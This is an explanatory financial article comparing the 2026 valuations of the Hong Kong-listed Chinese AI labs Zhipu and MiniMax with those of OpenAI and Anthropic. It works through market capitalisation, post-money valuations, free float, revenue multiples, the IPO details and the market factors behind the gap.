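# The valuation gap between Hong Kong-listed Chinese AI labs and OpenAI and Anthropic

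## How a listed company and a private one are valued

Large AI models are programs that learn from huge quantities of text, code, images or sound, and they power chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. Many companies that build them spend more than they earn and cover the difference by selling shares. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange one day apart. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis of the documents they gave to investors, they were the first pure-play AI companies in the world to go public, meaning that their main business is developing and selling their own models. Investors valued each at less than a tenth of OpenAI or Anthropic, the two leading US developers, which were both private at the time.

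That difference, the valuation gap, changed a lot over the following eleven months, as Zhipu's shares rose about twentyfold by June and then lost half their value by the end of August, and as Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. Measuring the gap takes some care because a listed company gets a new price every trading day, while a private company gets one only when investors buy its shares, which may happen a few times a year or less. A company's total value is also a poor guide to whether its shares are expensive, since a small company can cost more per dollar of sales than a large one.

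### The four companies

Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad and is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed on 8 January, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. It installs its GLM models on customers' own servers, which public bodies prefer for privacy, and also charges developers and companies to use them over the internet through an API, which lets one program call on another. Telecommunications firms and other public-sector clients supplied 43% of the installation revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. API sales rose from 15.2% of total revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% a year later, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026), which draws on Zhipu's half-year results.

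MiniMax listed on 9 January. Its best-known product is Talkie (Xingye in China), a companion app in which people chat with AI characters. It also runs a video generator, Hailuo AI, and an Open Platform that sells its models to developers and companies. Revenue in 2025 was $79 million, more than 70% of it from outside China, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). MiniMax's revenue, too, has shifted toward business customers. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes 63.4% of that half-year's $116.6 million in revenue to the Open Platform and other business services, up from 30.3% a year earlier.

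OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. It sells subscriptions to individuals and companies and charges developers to use its models. It has not listed, but PitchBook (2026), a private-company data provider, reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed an S-1, the document that registers shares with US regulators before a public sale.

Anthropic, also in San Francisco, makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) also names Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, as a main source of growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

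### Market capitalisation and post-money valuation

For a listed company the usual measure of worth is market capitalisation:

market capitalisation = latest share price × total number of shares

A company with 200 million shares that last traded at HK$50 each has a market capitalisation of HK$10 billion. If the next buyer pays HK$51 a share, its market capitalisation rises by HK$200 million, even if that person buys only a hundred shares.

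Market capitalisation should include every share with a claim on the company's money, whether or not anyone trades it. Which shares to count is less obvious when a company has several classes of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes, but only two, A and N, carry economic rights. The founders hold a single class F share through a jointly owned company. That share has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits, so it adds nothing to the market capitalisation.

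A private company has no daily price, so investors and reporters use the price from its latest sale of new shares:

post-money valuation = price of the newest shares × total number of shares, new ones included

Suppose founders, employees and early backers own 80 million shares, and a new investor pays $200 million for 20 million new ones, or $10 a share. The company now has 100 million shares and a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Dividing the $200 million raised by the 20% of the company sold gives the same figure. "Post-money" means that the valuation includes the investor's cash. Before the deal, the company was worth $800 million at the same share price.

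In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which took it past OpenAI. The new investors bought about 6.7% of the company, and the price they paid set the value of the other 93.3%. A valuation set this way remains the latest available until the next round closes, even if the business changes quickly in the meantime. According to Anthropic's own announcements, collected by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), its yearly sales pace rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. A valuation from February would have been badly out of date by then.

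Another problem with post-money figures is that they apply one price to every share, although a private company's shares usually aren't all alike. Investors in a funding round normally receive preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common of these rights is a liquidation preference, which means that if another firm buys the company, preferred holders get their money back before ordinary holders receive anything.

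To see how that right affects value, suppose the new investor's 20 million shares in the example above carry it, and the company is equally likely to be sold for $1.5 billion or $100 million. If it sells for $1.5 billion, the investor does better by waiving the preference and taking a fifth of the proceeds, $300 million. If it sells for $100 million, the investor takes all of it. The average is $200 million, which is what the investor paid, so $10 was a fair price for those shares, leaving aside interest and risk. The other 80 million shares bring in $1.2 billion or nothing, an average of $600 million, or $7.50 each. The whole company is therefore worth $800 million, and the post-money valuation of $1 billion is 25% too high.

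*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated the size of this error for 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The study took the terms of each company's shares from its legal filings and used a valuation model to work out what each class of share would receive across a range of possible futures, extending the two-outcome example. Adding up the values of the classes gave a fair value for the company. Reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double it.

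These estimates come from a model, with no market price to check them against, and the study appeared before Anthropic existed, but they are still useful for judging scale. If a US lab's reported valuation were 48% too high, its true value would be about a third lower, and a Chinese company that seemed to be worth 2% as much would really be worth about 3% as much. That correction is far too small to close a gap of tenfold or more.

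Listing removes most of this difficulty because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares at that point, as MiniMax's did automatically when it completed its listing. A listed company's market capitalisation has a different weakness, which is that investors can trade only a small fraction of the shares.

### Free float

Free float is the portion of a company's stock that investors can buy and sell in the market. Founders and state funds may hold large blocks they don't plan to sell. A lock-up agreement bars early holders from selling for a set period after the listing, and in Hong Kong, cornerstone investors make a similar promise in return for a guaranteed allotment in the offering. In June 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax each had a free float below 10%, according to the business site 虎嗅网's *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026).

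Market capitalisation applies the traded price to every share, including those that are locked up. This is reasonable because a locked-up ordinary share has the same claim on future profits as a traded one and has no other market price. But the total is easy to misread as a sum that somebody could collect. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 when it listed on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion. Those figures imply about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered only about 5.4% of the company. Between the opening and the close, market value fell by about $260 billion, more than three times what buyers had paid for the whole offering.

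A small float can also raise the share price. For example, a company with 100 million shares might be able to sell 5 million of them at $40 each to its most enthusiastic investors. To sell 30 million, it would also need less enthusiastic buyers, who would pay only $25. Its market capitalisation would therefore be $4 billion with a 5% float but $2.5 billion with a 30% float, even though the business is the same.

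The strength of this effect depends on how much investors disagree about the company's value. If most of them roughly agree, they will buy extra shares near the old price. Investors who know a lock-up is ending also have a reason to pay less beforehand, so a small float doesn't guarantee that the price will fall later. But it does mean the price may reflect the views of a small and unusually optimistic group.

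### Revenue multiples

To compare how expensive two companies are, investors often divide each one's value by its sales:

revenue multiple = company value ÷ one year of revenue

A company worth $10 billion with $500 million of yearly revenue has a multiple of 20, which means buyers pay $20 for each dollar of that revenue. The ratio of price to profit is a better measure for a mature business, but it is meaningless for a company that makes losses, and Zhipu and MiniMax both lost money in the first half of 2026.

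Deciding which year of revenue to use is difficult. Reported annual revenue comes from published accounts and may be many months old. Annualised revenue, also called ARR or run rate, scales a recent month or quarter up to a year. The two are nearly equal when sales are steady, but annualised revenue is higher when a company is growing fast. If revenue grows 10% every month, the latest month times 12 is 1.6 times the total of the past twelve months. At 20% a month, it is 2.25 times the total.

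Zhipu is an extreme case because it has grown faster than that at times. AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) gives its market capitalisation on 31 August as HK$556.4 billion, or about $71 billion. On the same day, management told investors that the annualised revenue of its cloud platform had reached $1.6 billion, calculated by multiplying August's revenue by 12. The platform therefore brought in about $133 million in August, almost as much as the whole company's revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of the year. *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？* (贾, 2026) notes that the same calculation using weekly revenue gives $2 billion. *跻身“万亿俱乐部* (可 and 陈, 2026) puts the company's revenue for all of 2025 at 724 million yuan. The multiples below use exchange rates of 7.8 Hong Kong dollars and 6.8 yuan to the US dollar.

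| Revenue measure for Zhipu | Revenue | Multiple on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, full year 2025 | $106 million | about 670 |
| Reported, twelve months to June 2026 | $219 million | about 330 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $281 million | about 250 |
| August 2026 × 12, cloud platform only | $1.6 billion | about 45 |
| Weekly rate scaled to a year, cloud platform only | $2 billion | about 36 |

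The highest multiple is nearly nineteen times the lowest, even though every row uses the same share price. Depending on the row chosen, one could defend calling Zhipu either absurdly expensive or fairly ordinary. Annualised revenue is probably closer to what buyers of a fast-growing company have in mind, but it assumes that the latest month's revenue will be repeated in each of the next eleven months.

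That assumption is weaker for AI labs than for the subscription software companies where ARR began. Their revenue is called "recurring" because customers sign long contracts and mostly renew them. 贾 argues that Zhipu's figure deserves a discount because the company booked 89.6% of its first-half revenue at a single point in time, largely as customers used the models, and customers who pay by use can stop at any moment. A single month may also be unusual. Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's story, reported by Axios, of a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set limits for its staff. Multiplying that month by 12 would turn the accident into $6 billion of yearly revenue.

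Companies also calculate their revenue run rates differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes. Zhipu's method is similar, and the difference matters little compared with the choice of date. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, or more than $46 billion a year, and a July run rate above $65 billion. The May valuation of $965 billion is about 21 times the first annual figure and 15 times the second.

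A less visible difference is how companies record sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to a model and the provider keeps $20, the lab can record $100 of revenue (gross accounting) or $80 (net accounting). Futurum Group points out that Anthropic's gross method makes its revenue look larger than that of companies reporting net. For a given valuation, higher revenue means a lower multiple, so Anthropic will seem somewhat cheaper than a rival that sells the same amount but reports net.

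### Size and expensiveness

Since a multiple is value divided by revenue, value is always revenue times the multiple. Dividing one company's value by another's gives an identity that separates the two questions:

value ratio = revenue ratio × ratio of multiples

The value ratio measures the gap. It is one company's value divided by another's on the same date, using the last post-money valuation for a private company that has no current price. The revenue ratio compares the companies' sales, and the ratio of multiples compares how much investors pay for each dollar of sales.

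Suppose company A is worth $20 billion and has annualised revenue of $200 million, while company B is worth $1 trillion and has annualised revenue of $25 billion. A's revenue multiple is 100 and B's is 40, so investors pay 2.5 times as much for a dollar of A's revenue. A is still worth only 2% as much as B because it has only 0.8% of B's revenue (0.8% × 2.5 = 2%).

The identity is true by definition, so it can't explain why investors pay a higher multiple for one company. It also holds even when the two companies' revenues are measured differently, which makes the comparison misleading. If A's revenue had grown 20% a month, its sales over the past twelve months would be only about $89 million. Using that figure for A and annualised revenue for B would give a revenue ratio of 0.36% and a ratio of multiples of 5.6. The product would still be 2% because the two errors cancel, but A would look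 more than twice as expensive relative to B as it does when both figures are annualised.

On 22 June 2026, Zhipu's market capitalisation reached HK$1.07 trillion (about $137 billion), a seventh of Anthropic's post-money valuation. 虎嗅网 calculated that Zhipu was valued at about 500 times its annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. That calculation used Zhipu's revenue figure from March. By early July, according to AIX财经, its annualised revenue had quadrupled to $1 billion. At that level, the same market capitalisation would be about 137 times revenue, still six times Anthropic's multiple.

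## January 2026: what Zhipu and MiniMax sold for

### How both companies came to Hong Kong

Zhipu originally planned to list in mainland China. In April 2025 it made a preliminary filing to sell A-shares, which trade in yuan on the mainland exchanges, but it later chose Hong Kong to attract a broader range of overseas investors, according to ChinaTalk. A digest attached to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) instead attributes the change to the mainland securities regulator, which sent no feedback on Zhipu's proposal to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Caixin labels the digest as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence, though both explanations could be true.

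Under Rule 8.05, Hong Kong's ordinary listing route, a company must pass one of three financial tests, which combine profit, market value, revenue and cash flow in different ways. Zhipu and MiniMax failed all three. They used Chapter 18C instead, a route for "specialist technology" companies with little revenue in fields such as AI. MiniMax applied as a "pre-commercial" company, meaning its sales were still below the chapter's revenue requirement. It said in its draft prospectus that it expected to meet that requirement with its 2025 results.

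Chapter 18C gives buyers extra protections, such as barring founders and certain large early investors from selling for a set period. Zhipu also warned buyers at the front of its prospectus about "inflated valuation due to the difficulty in valuing such companies", according to an English translation posted by saranormous.

Both companies wanted more money, although neither was about to run out. The Information pointed out that the Chinese lab DeepSeek could rely on its hedge-fund parent, while Zhipu and MiniMax depended largely on venture capital, which US limits on investment in Chinese AI had made scarcer. MiniMax expected to burn $27.9 million a month in 2025 and had about $1.05 billion available at the end of September, including unused bank credit, enough for just over three years at that rate. Zhipu burned 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025 and had 8.9 billion yuan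 available at the end of October, enough for about 27 months.

Early backers had their own reason to favour a listing because it would eventually let them sell, according to Shengyun Lu, a consultant quoted in eNCA's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*, an AFP report from the day of Zhipu's debut. The market was also unusually receptive. At least 25 companies listed in Hong Kong in December 2025, the busiest month since November 2019, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets*. Shares in one of them, the software maker Nuobikan, more than quadrupled in about a week.

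### The two offerings

Zhipu sold 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion ($558 million). According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters, that price valued the whole company at about HK$51 billion ($6.55 billion). The shares sold were therefore about 8.5% of the company.

Eleven cornerstone investors bought more than two-thirds of the offering for over HK$2.98 billion, according to Linklaters. Because they had promised to hold their shares for a fixed time, the new shares available for trading on the first day were worth at most HK$1.37 billion at the offer price, or about 2.7% of the company.

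Zhipu initially reserved 1,871,000 shares, 5% of the offering, for the Hong Kong public. Retail investors applied for 1,159 times the number available, according to the market-data site etnet, and someone who applied for the minimum of 100 shares had a 5% chance of getting them. If the 1,159 figure refers to the original retail portion, they ordered about 2.2 billion shares, roughly five times Zhipu's total share count.

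Such figures exaggerate demand. Applicants who expect to receive a tiny fraction of their order have a reason to ask for far more than they want, and Zhipu let a single applicant request up to 935,500 shares, costing about HK$110 million. Zhipu had set the price before the public could apply, so retail orders had no effect on how much it raised, and any excess demand could show up only in trading.

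MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165. It sought to raise up to $539 million, according to The Decoder, which cited Reuters. ChinaTalk reported that the largest investor paying in US dollars was the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, with $65 million. According to etnet, retail investors applied for 1,837 times the shares available to them, and the chance of getting a minimum allotment was 2.81%.

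MiniMax founder Yan Junjie and a colleague hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while outside investors hold Class A shares, which carry one. Both classes have the same claim on profits, so both count toward the company's market capitalisation.

The two companies treated US investors differently. Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu) barred US persons from its offering, citing US securities law and a 2025 rule on American investment in Chinese AI. MiniMax told investors that US buyers would probably have to notify the US Treasury within 30 days of purchase.

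Zhipu's shares opened 3.3% above the offer price on their first day of trading and briefly fell below it that morning, according to Caixin Global. They closed at HK$131.50, up 13.2% from the offer price (Cha, *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*, Bloomberg). MiniMax's shares debuted the next day and closed at about HK$345, 109% above its offer price.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
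|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January | 9 January |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Size of offering | $558 million | up to $539 million sought |
| Value of company at offer price | $6.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Share of company sold | 8.5% | about 8% |
| Retail orders per share available | 1,159 | 1,837 |
| First-day gain | 13% | 109% |
| Market capitalisation at first close | $7.4 billion | about $14 billion |

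MiniMax's value at the offer price is its $14 billion market capitalisation divided by 2.09, and the percentage sold assumes that it raised exactly $539 million. On those figures, the two companies had almost the same total value at their offer prices, and the difference between them at the end of the week came from trading.

A large first-day gain means a company might have raised more. The shares MiniMax sold for $539 million were worth about $1.13 billion by the close that day, so it gave up as much as $590 million, more than seven times its 2025 revenue. For Zhipu, the same calculation gives about $74 million. These are upper limits because the closing price reflected trades in a small number of shares, and MiniMax might not have found buyers for the whole offering at HK$345.

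### What the prospectuses disclosed

Both companies had to publish more detailed accounts for their offerings than OpenAI or Anthropic had published by then. Zhipu's figures ran to June 2025 and MiniMax's to September. The table gives costs and losses as multiples of revenue, so the different periods and currencies matter less.

| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
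|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan ($28 million) | $53.4 million |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| Research and development | 8.4 × revenue | 3.4 × revenue |
| Computing, mainly for training | 6.0 × revenue | 2.7 × revenue |
| Net loss | 12.4 × revenue | 9.6 × revenue |
| Adjusted net loss | 9.2 × revenue | 3.5 × revenue |

MiniMax's revenue had risen from $3.5 million in 2023 to $30.5 million in 2024, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was 2.7 times that of the same period of 2024. Its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, brought in $18.8 million over those nine months, including $11.2 million from advertising. Its video generator, Hailuo AI, brought in $17.5 million from about a fifth as many paying users.

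MiniMax's consumer products averaged 27.6 million monthly users, but only 1.8 million people paid during the period, spending an average of $15 each. The Open Platform had about 2,500 paying customers, who spent an average of $6,167 each. The platform and other business services accounted for 29% of revenue.

Zhipu had more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025, but its five largest accounted for 40% of its revenue, compared with 22% for MiniMax's five largest. Losing one or two large contracts would therefore have hurt Zhipu more.

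Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as running the models. Zhipu's was higher than MiniMax's but fell from 64.6% in 2023 to 56.3% in 2024 and 50% in the first half of 2025. Installing models on customers' own servers produced all of Zhipu's gross profit, with a margin of 59%, while its cloud business fell just short of covering its direct costs. MiniMax's margin rose from minus 24.7% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2024 and then 23.3%. MiniMax attributed the improvement to more efficient models and better use of its computing capacity.

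Training cost both companies far more than serving customers did. MiniMax spent about $142 million on cloud computing for training in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu's computing fees were 1.15 billion yuan in the first half, according to an AI-generated digest from Caixin Global. The digest's other figures for Zhipu's costs match the company's own. Training spending doesn't rise automatically with sales, so both companies could hope it would shrink relative to revenue. MiniMax's had already fallen from 460.8% of revenue in 2024 to 266.5% in the first nine months of 2025.

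The reported losses overstate how much money the companies were losing. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025, but $313 million of that was a change in the estimated value of its preferred shares. Accounting rules treated those shares as debt because holders could demand their money back. As investors valued MiniMax more highly, the debt grew, and the increase counted as a loss even though no cash left the company. The item disappeared when the shares converted at the listing. Excluding that item, share-based pay and listing costs, the loss was $186 million. Zhipu's accounts had a similar but smaller item.

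MiniMax also told investors about a lawsuit in which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery accused Hailuo AI of copying their characters. The company denied infringement and put the worst case at $75 million in statutory damages, almost as much as its 2025 revenue, but called that outcome extremely remote.

### The value ratios

Xu, in *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*, put OpenAI's value at about $500 billion and Anthropic's at about $350 billion. At their first closing prices, the Chinese companies were worth between 1.5% and 4% as much:

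| | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu ($7.4 billion) | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| MiniMax ($14 billion) | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Even together, Zhipu and MiniMax were worth only about 6% as much as Anthropic, so the usual description, "less than a tenth", is true but makes the gap sound much smaller than it was. The ratios depend somewhat on which day's share price is used. Xu valued Zhipu at about $9 billion after MiniMax's debut, which would raise it to 1.8% of OpenAI's valuation and 2.6% of Anthropic's.

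Anthropic's value is the least certain of the four. Xu called the $350 billion an estimate, and The Decoder had reported talks about a funding round at around $300 billion. At $300 billion, the ratios would rise to 2.5% for Zhipu and 4.7% for MiniMax, still less than half the 10% usually quoted.

### Revenue and multiples

The identity from the previous section (value ratio = revenue ratio × ratio of multiples) requires revenue for all four companies. In 2025, Zhipu's revenue was about $106 million and MiniMax's was $79 million. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published accounts for 2025 by January 2026, so the calculation uses rounded press estimates of $13 billion for OpenAI and $4.5 billion for Anthropic. These are much less reliable than the Chinese figures.

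On that basis, investors paid about 70 times 2025 revenue for Zhipu and 177 times for MiniMax, compared with 38 times for OpenAI and 78 times for Anthropic.

| | Value ratio | Revenue ratio | Ratio of multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu and OpenAI | 1.5% | 0.82% | 1.8 |
| Zhipu and Anthropic | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.9 |
| MiniMax and OpenAI | 2.8% | 0.61% | 4.6 |
| MiniMax and Anthropic | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.3 |

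In three of the four pairs, the Chinese lab was valued at a higher multiple of revenue than the American one, so the gap in value was smaller than the gap in revenue. OpenAI had about 165 times MiniMax's revenue but was worth 36 times as much. At OpenAI's multiple, MiniMax would have been worth about $3 billion instead of $14 billion, and Zhipu about $4 billion instead of $7.4 billion.

Zhipu and Anthropic are the exception. Zhipu was slightly cheaper per dollar of revenue, but the difference is too small to mean much. Zhipu was the more expensive of the two if Anthropic's 2025 revenue was above $5 billion or its value was $300 billion, and also at the $9 billion that Xu reported. Either way, nearly all of the gap between their valuations came from revenue. At equal multiples of revenue, Zhipu would have been worth 2.4% as much as Anthropic instead of 2.1%.

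The other three results don't depend on precise US figures. Zhipu would have been cheaper than OpenAI only if OpenAI's revenue had been below about $7.2 billion. MiniMax would have been cheaper than OpenAI only if OpenAI's revenue had been below $2.8 billion, and cheaper than Anthropic only if Anthropic's had been below $2 billion.

Anthropic looks much cheaper on annualised revenue. Its February sales pace of $14 billion a year would put its January value at 25 times revenue. The closest equivalent for MiniMax is its fourth-quarter 2025 revenue multiplied by four, about $102 million, which gives a multiple of 137. For Zhipu, it is second-half 2025 revenue doubled, about $157 million, which gives a multiple of 47.

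Zhipu's figure probably makes the company look too cheap, because Zhipu tends to book much of its revenue late in the year; only about a seventh of its 2024 revenue came in the first half. Using Anthropic's February sales pace also makes Anthropic look a little cheaper than it was in January, but its sales would have had to grow extraordinarily fast to account for the difference. Relative to recent sales, then, both Chinese companies were more expensive than Anthropic.

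Investors in January didn't yet have the full-year results, but they could calculate from the prospectuses that revenue over the latest available twelve months was about $67 million for Zhipu and $65 million for MiniMax. The first closing prices valued Zhipu at about 110 times that revenue and MiniMax at about 217 times.

Much of MiniMax's high multiple came from trading on 9 January, which made it by far the most expensive of the four companies relative to revenue. At their offer prices, MiniMax sold for about 85 times 2025 revenue and Zhipu for about 62 times. Both multiples were higher than OpenAI's and roughly in line with Anthropic's 78.

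### How the press and analysts read the prices

Zhipu's first day looked modest to some observers next to those of the Chinese chip companies Moore Threads and MetaX, whose shares had soared when they listed in December because investors hoped for domestic alternatives to Nvidia. The headline on Cha's report described Zhipu as "lagging hardware peers". MiniMax's 109% gain the next day made it harder to argue that investors generally preferred AI chipmakers to AI model developers.

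Xu described the Chinese companies' values as tiny next to those of the US giants, but saw the listings as evidence that investors wanted Chinese AI and that the technology could produce revenue and profit. Xu quoted HSBC analysts Liu Yiran and Zhang Heng, who pointed to strong demand and fast revenue growth at both companies. They expected Chinese businesses to begin shifting their spending from models and computing power toward applications in 2026, which would help developers earn money sooner. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, called the listing a real-world test of whether the company's technology could succeed commercially. He also expected low prices to win customers abroad. Zhipu was offering its coding assistant for about $3 a month, a fraction of what Anthropic charged.

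Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, was more cautious. He told AFP that the strong demand for shares reflected general optimism about Chinese AI. He thought there was a bubble and did not expect either company to make a profit soon. He believed that making a profit would require much cheaper computing and many more customers to share the cost. The Information had been even gloomier before the listings, treating the two companies' losses as a sign that smaller AI developers struggle without an older, profitable business to support them.

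The optimists and the sceptics were partly talking about different time spans. If MiniMax's shares had stayed at their first closing price, it would have needed about $364 million in revenue to bring its multiple down to OpenAI's. At its 2025 growth rate of 159% a year, that would take about 19 months. Zhipu, whose revenue grew 132% in 2025, would need eight to nine months. HSBC's forecast of faster sales could therefore justify a multiple well above OpenAI's, even if Zhao was right that profits were a long way off.

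## Why the Chinese labs were worth so much less

In January 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax each had between 0.6% and 2.4% of the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. That difference accounts arithmetically for most of the valuation gap, but doesn't explain why the Chinese labs sold so little. Analysts and investors have blamed Chinese customers' reluctance to pay, a shortage of computing power, US limits on investment, a general distrust of Chinese shares, and weaker models. Customers' reluctance to pay would reduce revenue, while investment limits and distrust of the shares would reduce the multiple of revenue at which the companies are valued. Anything that makes future sales slower or less profitable should also lower that multiple, since investors are mostly paying for later years.

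Much of the best data on prices and profit margins dates from later in 2026, so it is better evidence of how each mechanism works than of its exact strength in January.

### A small market with low prices

Chinese companies spend little on software. Fortune (2026) puts China's software market at roughly a quarter of the $237 billion US market and says that Chinese firms routinely build their own tools instead of buying them. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the AI-focused venture capital firm Leonis Capital, said in an interview quoted by Egypt Independent that Chinese consumers and businesses "do not pay for software".

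In a forecast available in January, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan expected China's market for large language models to reach 101.1 billion yuan ($14.5 billion) by 2030, according to eNCA. That is only slightly more than OpenAI's estimated revenue for 2025. ChinaTalk found in Zhipu's prospectus that the company had 6.6% of the Chinese market in 2024, second to the speech-recognition company iFlytek with 9.4%. If Zhipu kept that share, its revenue in China would be about $960 million in 2030.

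The forecast soon looked too low. The US research firm Rhodium Group estimated that seven Chinese developers had combined annualised model revenue of about $10.7 billion by the summer of 2026, including sales abroad (Bianews, *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*, 2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic together had about ten times as much.

Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) argues that the main difference is the labs' customers. Many potential buyers in China are manufacturers and wholesalers, which gain relatively little from AI and have thin profits to spend on it. The US has more software and financial companies, which gain more and can pay more. On this view, better Chinese models wouldn't close the gap quickly, because the customers would be the same.

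This explanation fits Zhipu, which sold mostly to Chinese institutions, better than MiniMax, which earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue abroad. MiniMax's difficulty was that it had far fewer users than OpenAI and earned very little from each. About 6% of its consumer apps' users paid, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, according to Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an account of research by Epoch AI, which tracks industry trends. But ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, while MiniMax's apps had 27.6 million monthly users. MiniMax's paying users spent an average of $15 over nine months, less than the $20 price of a single month of ChatGPT Plus. The apps' gross margin was only 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for MiniMax's sales to developers and businesses.

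Developers also paid much less for Chinese models. The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability* cites a mid-2026 Citi note that put Chinese prices as low as $0.18 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against an average of $4 for US firms. Setting the lowest Chinese price against the American average exaggerates the difference, and models also need different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Rhodium accounted for differences in token use by estimating the cost of a standard task. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) gives that cost as $0.04 to $0.50 for most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 for the most powerful Claude models. Those Claude models were therefore at least four times as expensive as most leading Chinese ones, even after Chinese labs had raised their prices that year.

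Competition kept Chinese prices low. Bloomberg's *China's OpenAI rivals unveil sales details ahead of stock debuts* describes Zhipu and MiniMax as survivors of a price war once known as the "Battle of One Hundred Models". Their strongest rivals were internet companies with other profitable businesses. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can use free AI tools to attract advertisers, and Alibaba can use them to sell cloud computing. Osawa reported in *China's AI Giveaway War* that Chinese technology firms gave away cash and goods over the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026 to attract chatbot users.

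All this usage brought in little money. According to Zhang, ByteDance's cloud business processed 49.5% of the tokens that customers used through China's public clouds in 2025, but earned only about $221 million from selling access to models. If its competitors charged similar prices, the whole market was worth about $450 million, or roughly 3% of OpenAI's revenue. At those prices, a startup with a tenth of the usage would have earned about $45 million.

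Cloud companies can also bundle computing, models and other services at prices that independent suppliers find hard to match, according to The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*. Some of these competitors had invested in the startups. ChinaTalk found that Tencent had invested in Zhipu, and that subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba had invested in MiniMax.

Both labs also faced competition from copies of Chinese models, including their own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, notes that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models and sell access to them, usually without paying the lab. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash this way on 26 August 2026 and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models and suppliers. Other companies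 began selling it within hours, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Zhang reports that Zhipu's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, and its daily volume fell by 70%, although total use of the model rose by 17%.

DeepSeek has the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Zhipu seems to have understood the risk early, since it predicted in its prospectus that closed models would lead in commercial and business use. But publishing weights attracts developers who might otherwise ignore a little-known Chinese lab, and Xiao thought companies had no alternative when customers were unwilling to pay.

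Low prices should reduce the revenue multiple as well as revenue. Rhodium estimated gross margins in the first half of 2026 at about 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax, compared with about 65% for Anthropic. If investors cared only about gross profit and nothing else differed, Zhipu should have had about 40% of Anthropic's multiple, and MiniMax about 28%.

PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) makes a similar adjustment between the two American labs, estimating that a dollar of Anthropic's revenue was worth about $2.20 of OpenAI's because Anthropic had more business customers, longer contracts and faster growth in spending by existing clients. By those standards, each dollar of sales from MiniMax's companion apps should have been worth very little.

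### Computing power

The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the limits several times. A lab with fewer or slower chips can run fewer experiments, must train smaller models or take longer to train them, and has less capacity for paying customers. This should reduce the lab's revenue, and also the multiple of revenue at which investors value it if they expect the shortage to limit growth.

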